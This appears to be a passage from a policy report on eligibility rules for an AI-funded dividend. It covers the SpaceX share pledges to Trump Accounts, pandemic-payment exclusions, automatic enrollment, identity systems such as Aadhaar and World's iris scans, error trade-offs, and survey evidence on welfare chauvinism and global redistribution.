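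On October 19, Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX, which also develops AI, to "every kid in America". Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the gift at roughly $10.8 billion. On November 25, SpaceX announced that it would give one newly issued share, and Musk said he would match it with another. But the shares would now go to "every active Trump Account", according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*. A day later, CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026) still described the gift as two shares for every child in the country.

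The new wording excludes children in America who can't get a suitable Social Security number, including most children without permission to stay and many whose parents have temporary visas. But it could include an American child in Lisbon who has one.

It also raises the question of what "active" means. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX hadn't said whether unclaimed accounts would count. Its shares closed at $127.44 on the day of the announcement, so two were worth about $255. The table shows what the gift would cost under three readings of "active". The number of claimed accounts is a rough guess that counts everyone who signed up before October as having claimed.

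| Meaning of "active" | Accounts | Value of two shares each |
|---|---|---|
| Any account that exists | Almost 70 million | $17.8 billion |
| Any account with money in it | 27 million | $6.9 billion |
| Only accounts that an adult has claimed | Perhaps 10 million | $2.5 billion |

Most families had not claimed their accounts when SpaceX made its pledge. Marsden (2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of the automatically opened accounts had been claimed after the first week. The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan had paid for $250 deposits for 25 million children aged 10 and under in areas with median household incomes below $150,000. In late November Dell said that over 90 percent of those accounts were still unclaimed. The Dells' deposits count toward the money already in the accounts, so SpaceX could presumably put shares in unclaimed accounts too.

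The pledge probably persuaded many parents to act. An investor who campaigns for the accounts said in early December that adults had claimed 3 million of them in seven days (Tronco, *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*, 2026). But by then only about 1.7 million children had received the government's $1,000, which the Wall Street Journal estimated was roughly a quarter of those eligible (quoted in Political Wire, *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts*, 2026).

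SpaceX wrote "currently active", which could mean that the list was fixed on November 25, much as Congress fixed the list of Native shareholders in 1971. But on December 6 Musk urged parents to claim their children's accounts, which suggests he considers the list still open. He said he hoped to distribute the first shares within about a week. His own matching shares have to wait until June 2027, because he agreed not to part with his stock for a year after SpaceX went public. A baby born between the two distributions might get two shares, one or none, depending on which dates the donors use.

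Tronco reports that as of December 8, SpaceX hadn't said whether unclaimed accounts would qualify. Musk had promised another share "to all kids in America every year", which goes back to the original wording. Neither he nor the company has explained how that would work. Children who do receive shares generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year they turn 17, whichever comes first.

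### Citizens excluded because of a relative's papers

The CARES Act, the law behind the first pandemic checks in 2020, paid up to $1,200 per adult and $500 per child under 17. Some citizens who lived in the United States and had Social Security numbers got nothing because of whom they had married. If a couple filed a joint tax return, both spouses needed a Social Security number, except in some military families. Many immigrants without permission to stay pay taxes under a different kind of number. If a citizen filed jointly with a spouse who had only that number, neither the couple nor their children received a payment.

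The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the rule excluded 3.7 million children and 1.7 million spouses who were citizens or green-card holders. In addition, about 10 million immigrants were excluded because they themselves had no Social Security number.

Congress changed the rule in two steps. In December 2020 it approved a second payment, of $600, and let a spouse and children with Social Security numbers receive it even if the other spouse had none. The change also applied to the first payment, which these families could claim on their next tax return. Children whose parents both lacked numbers had to wait until March 2021, when Congress approved a third payment, of $1,400, and included every dependent who had a number.

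| Family with two citizen children | First payment, as passed in March 2020 | First and second payments, after December 2020 | Third payment, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents have numbers | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| One parent has a number, and the couple files jointly | Nobody | That parent and the children | That parent and the children |
| Neither parent has a number | Nobody | Nobody | The children |

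If the mother of the roofer's children also has no number, his family is in the last row. In that case, the government paid his children nothing in 2020 and $1,400 each in 2021, although their citizenship hadn't changed.

Congress took both approaches in the 2025 tax law. An early version would have required a parent to have a Social Security number before a child could benefit from a Trump Account, but the Latin Times reports that the Senate dropped that condition. The same law now requires at least one parent to have a number to claim the child tax credit, a yearly tax reduction for parents. A tax expert told Quartz before the law passed that this could exclude at least two million children who are citizens. The roofer's children can therefore have Trump Accounts, but their parents can't claim the credit for them.

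Even a rule that bases eligibility only on the child can fail if a parent is afraid to apply. To claim an account, the roofer would have to identify himself to the Treasury, whose tax agency agreed in 2025 to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. That agreement led to lawsuits. He may well decide that a few hundred dollars in an account his children can't use for years isn't worth the risk.

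### Opening accounts automatically or asking people to apply

Asking people to apply is cheap for the government, but many eligible people never apply. The sign-up rate for Trump Accounts under the old rules was about 10 percent after almost three months, partly because the program was new. In a September survey described in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), 55 percent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts and 38 percent planned to open one, but only 5 percent had. Maine has given newborns money for college since 2009. When parents had to opt in, about 40 percent of families enrolled.

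Better evidence comes from an experiment in Oklahoma in 2007. Researchers chose about 2,700 newborns at random and gave half of them a college savings account with $1,000 in it, without asking the parents to apply. Practically all of those children had an account, but only a few percent of the other half did, because parents in that group had to open one themselves. The researchers also invited parents in the first group to open an additional account of their own. Only about one in six did, even though they could get more money by doing so.

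The government often already has the information it asks people to provide. An expert made this point to PBS before the Treasury switched to automatic enrollment in Trump Accounts. A child needs a Social Security number to have an account, so the Social Security Administration has a list of everyone eligible. Donors also preferred to reach all children, "not just children whose parents have the awareness to opt in", according to the Treasury's rules as Rubin and Ebeling quote them. For newborns, the government plans to open an account when parents request a Social Security number at the hospital.

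Automatic enrollment can still leave people unpaid if someone has to request the money. Opening 60 million accounts enrolled almost every eligible child but didn't deliver the $1,000, because the 2025 law requires a taxpayer to ask for it. The same problem affected the 2020 checks. The government used tax returns to pay most people automatically, but an estimated 12 million people who didn't file returns had to ask for the money. States already had records of about 9 million of them through food stamps or Medicaid.

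Some children have no obvious adult to act for them. In March 2026, before automatic enrollment, a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) listed who could open an account for a child who wasn't claiming the $1,000. A legal guardian came first, then a parent, an adult brother or sister, and a grandparent. The Treasury asked for comments on what to do about orphans, foster children and children in the care of a state. A dividend paid to adults on behalf of children would need rules for these children too, and those rules might have to stop a state from using a foster child's payment to cover her care.

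### National registers and iris scans

An automatic payment needs a list that covers nearly everyone. The United States lacks a register like Austria's, but it could combine tax, Social Security and immigration records to pay a dividend. Some poorer countries are better prepared than people expect. Malawi registered about nine million people aged 16 and over in roughly six months in 2017, so the farmer probably has a national identity card. But around 800 million people worldwide still have no official proof of identity.

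India has enrolled more than a billion people in Aadhaar, a system that links a number to fingerprints and iris scans. In the state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a rule that made people prove their identity with Aadhaar when they collected subsidized food. The government introduced the rule in some areas before others, in random order. It didn't reduce theft and waste on average, and people who hadn't yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10 percent less food. When officials later used the new records to cut supplies to shops, theft fell sharply, but eligible families also received much less food.

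The same researchers had found better results in Andhra Pradesh, where the government used fingerprint cards to pay pensions and public-works wages. Theft from the wage program fell by about 40 percent, and there was no sign that the cards shut out eligible people. One likely reason is that people without a working card could still get paid. Identity checks seem to do much less harm when people whose scans fail can prove who they are in another way.

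A private scheme called World, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a metal ball called an Orb. The scan produces a code that the system compares with earlier codes to make sure nobody signs up twice. Those who pass get a digital ID and, in many countries, some of the project's cryptocurrency. World's founders have suggested that such a system could distribute a basic income funded by AI. By late 2025, World had verified more than 17 million people.

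World's method suits a payment to every person on Earth, which would only require checking that each recipient is a different human being. It would be much less useful for a national dividend, because an iris doesn't show whether the nurse has a green card or how long the teacher has been away. Officials would still need the documents that the scan was meant to replace. The Orb also accepts only adults, so the farmer's children couldn't sign up.

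It is also hard to ensure that the person scanned gets the money. Soon after World began, people in poorer countries were selling verified accounts to strangers for small sums. A buyer with 1,000 accounts could collect 1,000 dividends, even though each account came from a different real person. Regulators have objected for other reasons. Brazil banned payments for scans in 2025, arguing that people who need money can't freely consent. Later that year, the Philippine privacy regulator ordered World to stop collecting data, so the call-center agent in Manila couldn't have relied on World for a payment.

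### Missing eligible people and paying ineligible ones

Any check can lead to refusing someone who qualifies (an exclusion error) or paying someone who doesn't (an inclusion error). Asking for more proof usually reduces inclusion errors and increases exclusion errors.

Suppose 100 million eligible people and 2 million ineligible ones apply for a $1,000 dividend. A loose check requires one document, and a strict check requires three. The rates below are invented.

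| | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible people refused | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Eligible people refused | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share of ineligible people caught | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| Ineligible people paid | 1 million | 200,000 |

The strict check saves $800 million by stopping 800,000 wrong payments, but it also withholds $3 billion from 3 million people who qualify. The government should prefer it only if paying one person who doesn't qualify is worse than refusing 3.75 people who do. Total spending falls by $3.8 billion, and a careless official might report all of that as fraud prevented, which would make the check seem more effective than it is.

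The result depends heavily on how many ineligible people apply. Let E be the number of eligible applicants and I the number of ineligible ones. If a stricter check refuses an extra share r of the eligible and catches an extra share c of the ineligible, it reduces the total number of errors only when:

c × I > r × E

In the example, eligible people outnumber ineligible people by 50 to 1. For the extra ineligible people caught to outnumber the extra eligible people refused, the strict check would have to catch more than 50 extra percentage points of ineligible people for each extra point of eligible people it refuses. It catches only about 13.

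If swindlers created 300 million false accounts for a worldwide payment with online sign-up, the same strict check would stop 120 million more wrong payments but would also refuse 3 million more real people. Fraud on that scale would make something like an iris scan easier to justify for a global fund than for a country that already has records of most of its residents.

Governments tend to notice inclusion errors more because auditors can find them. In June 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported, based on a comparison with death records, that the Treasury had sent almost 1.1 million pandemic payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died. Nobody has a similar list of eligible people who didn't finish applying. A dividend agency could estimate how many eligible people went unpaid by picking a few thousand residents at random each year and checking whether they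 qualified and were paid.

Officials can reduce both errors by using more than one test. They could pay most people from existing records, ask for more proof only when records conflict, and accept a letter from a school or clinic when someone has lost a card. In doubtful cases, they could pay first and check later, since it is fairly easy to deduct a mistaken $1,000 from next year's dividend. Wrongly refusing someone is harder to put right. The waitress in Ohio needed her $1,200 in April 2020 but couldn't claim it until 2021.

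## Checking whether voters would support the rule

Any eligibility rule has to pass a legislature and survive the next few elections. Its drafter needs to know whether voters would accept paying the nurse in Houston or the farmer in Malawi, and whether including them would put everyone else's payment at risk. No pollster seems to have asked Americans these questions about an AI dividend, so most of the evidence comes from research on basic income, welfare and foreign aid.

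### What welfare chauvinism is and how researchers measure it

The political scientists Jørgen Goul Andersen and Tor Bjørklund introduced the term "welfare chauvinism" in 1990, in a study of the Progress Parties of Denmark and Norway. Many of those parties' voters liked the welfare state but wanted to keep it for their own people. A welfare chauvinist can therefore favor generous pensions and high taxes on the rich. The view differs from wanting less immigration, since someone can oppose new arrivals and still think immigrants already in the country should get the same benefits as everyone else.

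Asking people when immigrants should get the same rights as citizens is the simplest way to measure voter support. Researchers can also run experiments that compare what people would give an immigrant with what they would give a native in the same position. *Adding economic insult to chauvinistic injury?* reports experiments on unemployment benefits in Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents in all three countries wanted less generous treatment for immigrants, even after the researchers allowed for assumptions about work ethic and job experience. Respondents were less chauvinistic toward immigrants with higher incomes, which would help the nurse more than the roofer in Atlanta.

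A subtler method is to change the order of the questions. Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed more than 20,000 people in the United States and five European countries. They asked a randomly chosen group about immigrants before redistribution, and asked everyone else about redistribution first. The people who had already answered questions about immigrants supported less redistribution and gave less to charity. The differences were modest, but they appeared even though the questions didn't criticize immigrants.

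Respondents also misjudged the facts badly. Americans guessed on average that legal immigrants made up 36 percent of the population, when the true figure was about 10 percent. Telling people the real numbers didn't raise their support for redistribution, apparently because the correction also made them think about immigrants. Bruni's *In-group bias in preferences for redistribution* found a slightly more encouraging result in Italy. When people learned that immigrants made up a smaller share of the poor than they had thought, their views on redistribution often didn't change, but they became less likely to support excluding immigrants from the welfare state.

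These results suggest that a drafter can't avoid the subject of immigration by paying only citizens. A clause that bars non-citizens probably makes people think about immigrants about as much as one that includes them.

### Experiments on who a basic income covers

In 2003, Ann-Helén Bay and Axel West Pedersen asked Norwegian voters about a basic income. Support was high at first but fell once respondents heard that non-citizens would be included. In the University of Bergen's *Popular support for a basic income among Norwegian voters*, Bay and Pedersen describe a "substantial sensitivity" to the immigration issue. They repeated the experiment in 2021 and expected a weaker effect because other studies suggested that Norwegians had become more tolerant. The 2003 result is good evidence that including non-citizens can reduce support, but it is a poor guide to how much support would fall now.

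Other researchers have used choice experiments, also called conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two versions of a policy with randomly assigned features. Because each feature appears with many combinations of the others, researchers can estimate how much it raises or lowers support by itself.

Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo (2021), in *What's not to like?*, ran one in Finland in March 2019. Their versions of a cash payment differed in who was covered, the amount, the conditions and the source of the money, among other things. Respondents rated each version from 0 to 10 by how likely they were to vote for it. Whether a version covered citizens or residents made no significant difference. Other features mattered more:

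- Versions funded by taxing the highest incomes averaged 4.96, the best score of any feature.
- Versions for people who were looking for work or couldn't work averaged 4.66.
- Versions with no conditions averaged 4.49.
- Versions that required training or community work averaged 4.17.

These differences look small on a ten-point scale, but each is the effect of changing one feature while everything else varies.

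The Finnish result is encouraging for the nurse, but it has limits. The experiment compared a citizenship requirement with residence requirements of at least six months, so nobody rated a payment that began on arrival. The analysis covered 653 people, too few to rule out a small effect. Finland also had relatively few immigrants.

In a Spanish experiment with the same design, limiting a payment to citizens also made no difference to support on average, but there it did raise support for the versions that paid everyone instead of only the poor or children. Those versions most resemble a dividend.

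Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Clau Dermont ran an earlier choice experiment in Finland and Switzerland. According to Rincón and colleagues, support depended most on who was entitled to the payment, how generous it was and how it was funded. So voters in some choice experiments care a good deal about who is covered, although the 2019 Finnish experiment found no gap between citizens and residents.

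The Norwegian and Finnish results conflict less than they seem to, because Bay and Pedersen drew respondents' attention to non-citizens, whereas the Finnish respondents saw citizenship as one line among six and could easily ignore it. Debate about an AI dividend might begin as in the Finnish study, with most people thinking about the money and the companies. Opponents would then try to draw attention to non-citizens, as the Norwegian study did.

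The Finnish experiment also suggests that a small dividend may be less popular. Versions that paid €200 a month, the amount Van Parijs proposed for his eurodividend, had less support than versions that covered living costs. Sanders's fund would pay even less, about $85 a month to each US resident.

### When Europeans would give immigrants equal rights

In 2016 and 2017, interviewers for the European Social Survey, a large academic survey, asked when immigrants should get the same social benefits and services as citizens. Roughly four in ten respondents chose "after they have worked and paid taxes for at least a year", the most common answer. About three in ten would wait until the immigrants became citizens. Fewer than one in ten said never, and the rest would grant equal benefits and services on arrival or after a year's residence, whether or not the immigrants had worked.

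Under the most common answer, the nurse would easily qualify. The roofer might too, since he works and pays taxes. But the question didn't mention people without permission to stay, and many respondents would probably have answered differently about them.

A work requirement fits badly with an unconditional dividend. It would exclude a newcomer's children and her retired mother, and none of the three schedules considered earlier for the first five years depends on whether anyone has worked. A drafter could come closer to what these Europeans want by counting a year toward the waiting period whenever the newcomer's household files a tax return. The return would also count for children and a non-working spouse, but people who earn too little to file would need another way to qualify.

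The same survey asked about a basic income that the government would pay to "everyone", without defining the word. About a third of people in Norway and Switzerland were in favor, compared with about 80 percent in Lithuania. *Contradictory welfare conditioning* (Diermeier, Niehues and Reinecke, 2020) examined people in 20 European countries who supported a basic income but also wanted conditions on immigrants' access to the welfare state. People who hold both views presumably took "everyone" to mean something narrower. High support for a universal payment is therefore weak evidence that voters want to pay immigrants.

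Political parties have noticed this combination of views. Diermeier and Niehues observe in *The difficulties of universal redistribution in times of welfare chauvinism* that radical-right parties now tend to campaign for redistribution to natives instead of campaigning against welfare. An AI dividend for citizens would fit that platform.

### Support for paying people in other countries

Public support for sending money abroad is higher than most people would guess. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, tested support for a scheme that would auction carbon emission permits and use the money to pay every adult in the world the same amount. After being told what the scheme would cost a typical person in their own country, 54 percent of Americans supported it, as did 76 percent of people in France, Germany, Spain and the United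 Kingdom taken together.

People may have said they supported the scheme only to look generous. The researchers gave one random group a list of policies that included the scheme and another group the same list without it, and asked only how many of the policies each person supported. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the scheme without anyone having to reveal their view of it. This implied 52 percent support among Americans, close to the 54 percent who supported it when asked directly, so there was little sign of pretending. When the researchers asked people to sign a petition and said they would send the results to the head of state's office, support fell by 7 percentage points in Europe and hardly at all in the United States.

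Arguments reduced support more, by 11 percentage points among Americans who first read three in favor of the scheme and six against. Fabre and colleagues chose this unequal mix to imitate a hostile campaign. The wording also mattered. In an earlier survey covering 20 countries, they described a carbon tax that would fund a global basic income and spelled out the costs. The policy had no majority in the English-speaking countries, even when people without an opinion were excluded.

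*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a survey in which 12,001 people in eleven rich countries said how they would divide the money from a global wealth tax among five uses, one of which was public services in low-income countries. On average they gave those services 17.5 percent, slightly less than the 20 percent they would get from an equal split. The same share of Sanders's $350 billion would be $61 billion a year, or about $37 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity. The survey doesn't show that Americans would agree to that, because they were dividing a tax that other countries would pay too, and Sanders's fund would hold only what the US government collected.

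Voters may not mind much whether the money goes through foreign governments. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports that 73.5 percent of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, support their country giving 0.5 percent of national output to governments in poor countries. Support was about the same if the money went directly to people there. About 60 percent would donate 0.5 percent of their own income if everyone in rich countries did the same and this ended extreme poverty.

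But people want assurance that the money arrives. In the survey by Fabre and colleagues, 62 percent wanted more foreign aid, though most of them attached conditions. The most common condition, chosen by 73 percent of those who set any, was certainty that the aid would reach people in need.

### Surveys about AI wealth

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a 2026 global survey on why and how AI wealth should be shared. The project, which studies public input on AI, ran the survey with the Windfall Trust and received responses from 1,041 people in 64 countries. As the reason for sharing the benefits, 46 percent chose that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent chose compensation for lost jobs, and only 13 percent chose payment for the use of their personal data. Compensation for lost jobs was slightly ahead of shared knowledge in Europe, 41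 percent to 39, and 50 percent chose it in the Middle East and North Africa.

When asked which regions a global fund should serve first, 64 percent of respondents chose the places where people are poorest, even if AI didn't cause the poverty. That puts the farmer in Malawi ahead of the call-center agent in Manila. If money were short, 55 percent would give more to fewer people in real need rather than a little to many. This fits a poverty-based fund better than an equal dividend.

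Support for cash depended on the question. When asked what they would want if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of people wanted free public services for their own community, and only 10 percent wanted direct cash. But 67 percent thought a global fund should send cash straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to run them. Corruption in distributing the money was the most common worry about a fund, named by 49 percent. People may also have answered differently because they were picturing their own town in one question and strangers abroad in the other.

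These numbers aren't estimates of world opinion, and the project calls the exercise a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so everyone had reliable internet access. Two thirds were under 35, and the group was more urban than the world as a whole. The sample therefore misses people like the farmer. It also averages about 16 people per country, which is far too few to describe opinion in any one country. The Windfall Trust is interested in a global dividend. Respondents were also judging a hypothetical fund that would cost them nothing.

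In the United States, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 about the stock transfer at the center of Sanders's bill. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 69 percent were in favor, and support was still 64 percent when the idea was linked to Sanders. The results Tilo describes are about taking the stock and don't cover whether non-citizens should be paid. The 69 percent could therefore include both people who want checks only for citizens and people who want them for every resident.

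American polls on basic income usually specify who would be paid, so they don't show whom voters would include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collects the wording that the Pew Research Center used in 2020 and the Public Policy Institute of California used in 2024. Both organizations asked about $1,000 a month "for all adult citizens", which excludes noncitizens such as the nurse. In Pew's poll, 45 percent of Americans were in favor and 54 percent against, but those figures don't measure support for paying all residents.

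A pollster could fill this gap cheaply by describing the same dividend to several random groups and changing only the recipients. One group would hear that it goes only to citizens, another that it goes to citizens and green-card holders, and a third that it goes to everyone living in the country. The pollster would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. If Verasight had split its sample in half, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 7 points or more.

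### Does excluding migrants make a program last?

People who would pay only citizens sometimes argue that this protects the program, because opponents can easily attack a program that includes newcomers if voters resent sharing with them. A related prediction, known as the New Liberal Dilemma, is that Europe's universal welfare states will lose natives' support as immigration rises.

According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Sceptics of welfare schemes don't increase with more immigrants* (2022), people who dislike other ethnic groups oppose welfare more strongly where those groups are larger, but the number of such people doesn't grow. Their stronger opposition could still matter in a close election, because people with strong views are more likely to organize and vote.

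Past cuts suggest that including migrants in a program mainly puts the migrants' own benefits at risk. In January 2024, California opened its public health insurance for people on low incomes to undocumented adults of all ages. Two years later, it stopped enrolling new adults from that group because it was short of money. Illinois closed a similar program for immigrants aged 42 to 64 in July 2025. Both states kept the main health programs that cover citizens. Denmark's 2002 cuts also reduced benefits for newcomers but not for Danes.

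Exclusion hasn't reliably protected programs either. The 1996 US welfare law that made many immigrants wait for benefits also replaced the main cash program for poor families with a fixed grant to the states, which has since lost about half its value to inflation. Iran excluded Afghans, then let inflation reduce the value of its payment to Iranians. Alaska, which includes green-card holders, has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Even the Klimabonus continued for two years after the dispute over asylum seekers, until the government needed the money.

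These examples can't settle the question, since governments that include migrants may differ in other ways from those that don't. But the evidence falls well short of showing that a dividend must exclude the nurse to survive. It is more defensible to claim that her payment would be less secure than the bus driver's. A drafter could put the rule on non-citizens in a separate clause, so that a later Congress could change it without reopening the whole law. This would protect the bus driver's payment but make the nurse's easier to take away.

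### Do universal programs provoke less resentment?

One argument that universal programs provoke less resentment is that they make non-citizens less visible among the recipients. Non-citizens would be about 7 percent of recipients if every US resident were paid, but 13 percent if the program were limited to the poor and non-citizens were twice as likely as citizens to qualify. A needs test also invites people to ask whether each recipient deserves the money. Albrekt Larsen (2011) explains that the political scientist Martin Gilens traced opposition to welfare in the United States to a stereotype of Black Americans as lazy, not to a general dislike of them.

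Some survey evidence supports this. Tim Reeskens and Wim van Oorschot found in the 2008 European Social Survey that people who wanted benefits to go mainly to the neediest were also the most restrictive toward immigrants. Diermeier and Niehues conclude that a basic income is more popular than extra spending targeted at vulnerable groups such as immigrants, but they also find that supporters of a basic income are prone to welfare chauvinism.

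Universal programs aren't always more popular than targeted ones. In the Spanish choice experiment, payments for people in need averaged 4.48 out of 10 and payments for everyone 4.17, while the Finnish results showed no clear difference. In *Ambivalent values*, Goul Andersen (2011) found that many people prefer targeted benefits when asked about principles, even in Denmark, which is known for universal ones. People can also resent universal cash because newcomers get it without having contributed anything. Rincón and colleagues cite two earlier studies, including Bay and Pedersen's, in which worries about immigration weakened support for universal payments.

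So universality probably protects the poor from resentment better than it protects immigrants. If the aim is to include the nurse, a better argument to voters may be that she has worked and paid taxes for six years. How the payments are funded may matter more than universality or her work record. Taxing the rich was the most popular feature in both choice experiments, and in Spain it made payments to everyone about as popular as payments to the needy. Voters who favor taxing the rich could also favor a fund built from AI companies' stock.

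### Where polls and votes part

Switzerland voted on a basic income in June 2016. The proposed constitutional amendment was meant to let "the whole population" live in dignity, and it left the amount and the funding to a later law. It won 23 percent of the vote. In the European Social Survey a few months later, about a third of people in Switzerland favored a basic income. The gap may be partly because about a quarter of the country's residents are foreigners, who can't vote in national referendums. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month per adult, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote on a dividend of $85.

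American states have had different results when voters decided whether to share public benefits with immigrants without legal status. In 1994, 59 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 187, which would have denied these immigrants schooling and most health care, though judges blocked nearly all of it. In 2012, a similar share of Maryland's voters approved letting some young people without legal status pay the lower university fees charged to residents. Arizona's voters did the same in 2022, with 51 percent in favor. Both later measures covered students who had attended local high schools, and Maryland's also required tax returns. These conditions fit the European preference for people who have lived in a country for a while and contributed to it.

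Stated support and policy differ most on foreign aid. Nearly three quarters of people in rich countries say they would back giving 0.5 percent of national output in aid, but in February 2025 the British government announced it would cut aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defense. People who answer a survey about aid don't usually have to choose between aid and their own country's defense.

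Voters also rarely think about global inequality. When Fabre let people write freely about what concerned them, they mostly mentioned the cost of living, and almost nobody named global inequality as a neglected issue. Yet his choice experiment suggests that a candidate could raise it without losing votes. Adding an international tax on millionaires, with 30 percent of the money going to health and education in low-income countries, made a political program 4 percentage points more likely to win a respondent's vote, while cutting development aid made a program 4 points less likely to win it.

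Few candidates try, perhaps partly because people underestimate each other's support. The typical respondent underestimated support for the global carbon scheme in their own country by 16 points. A politician who makes the same mistake would avoid the subject even where most voters agree.
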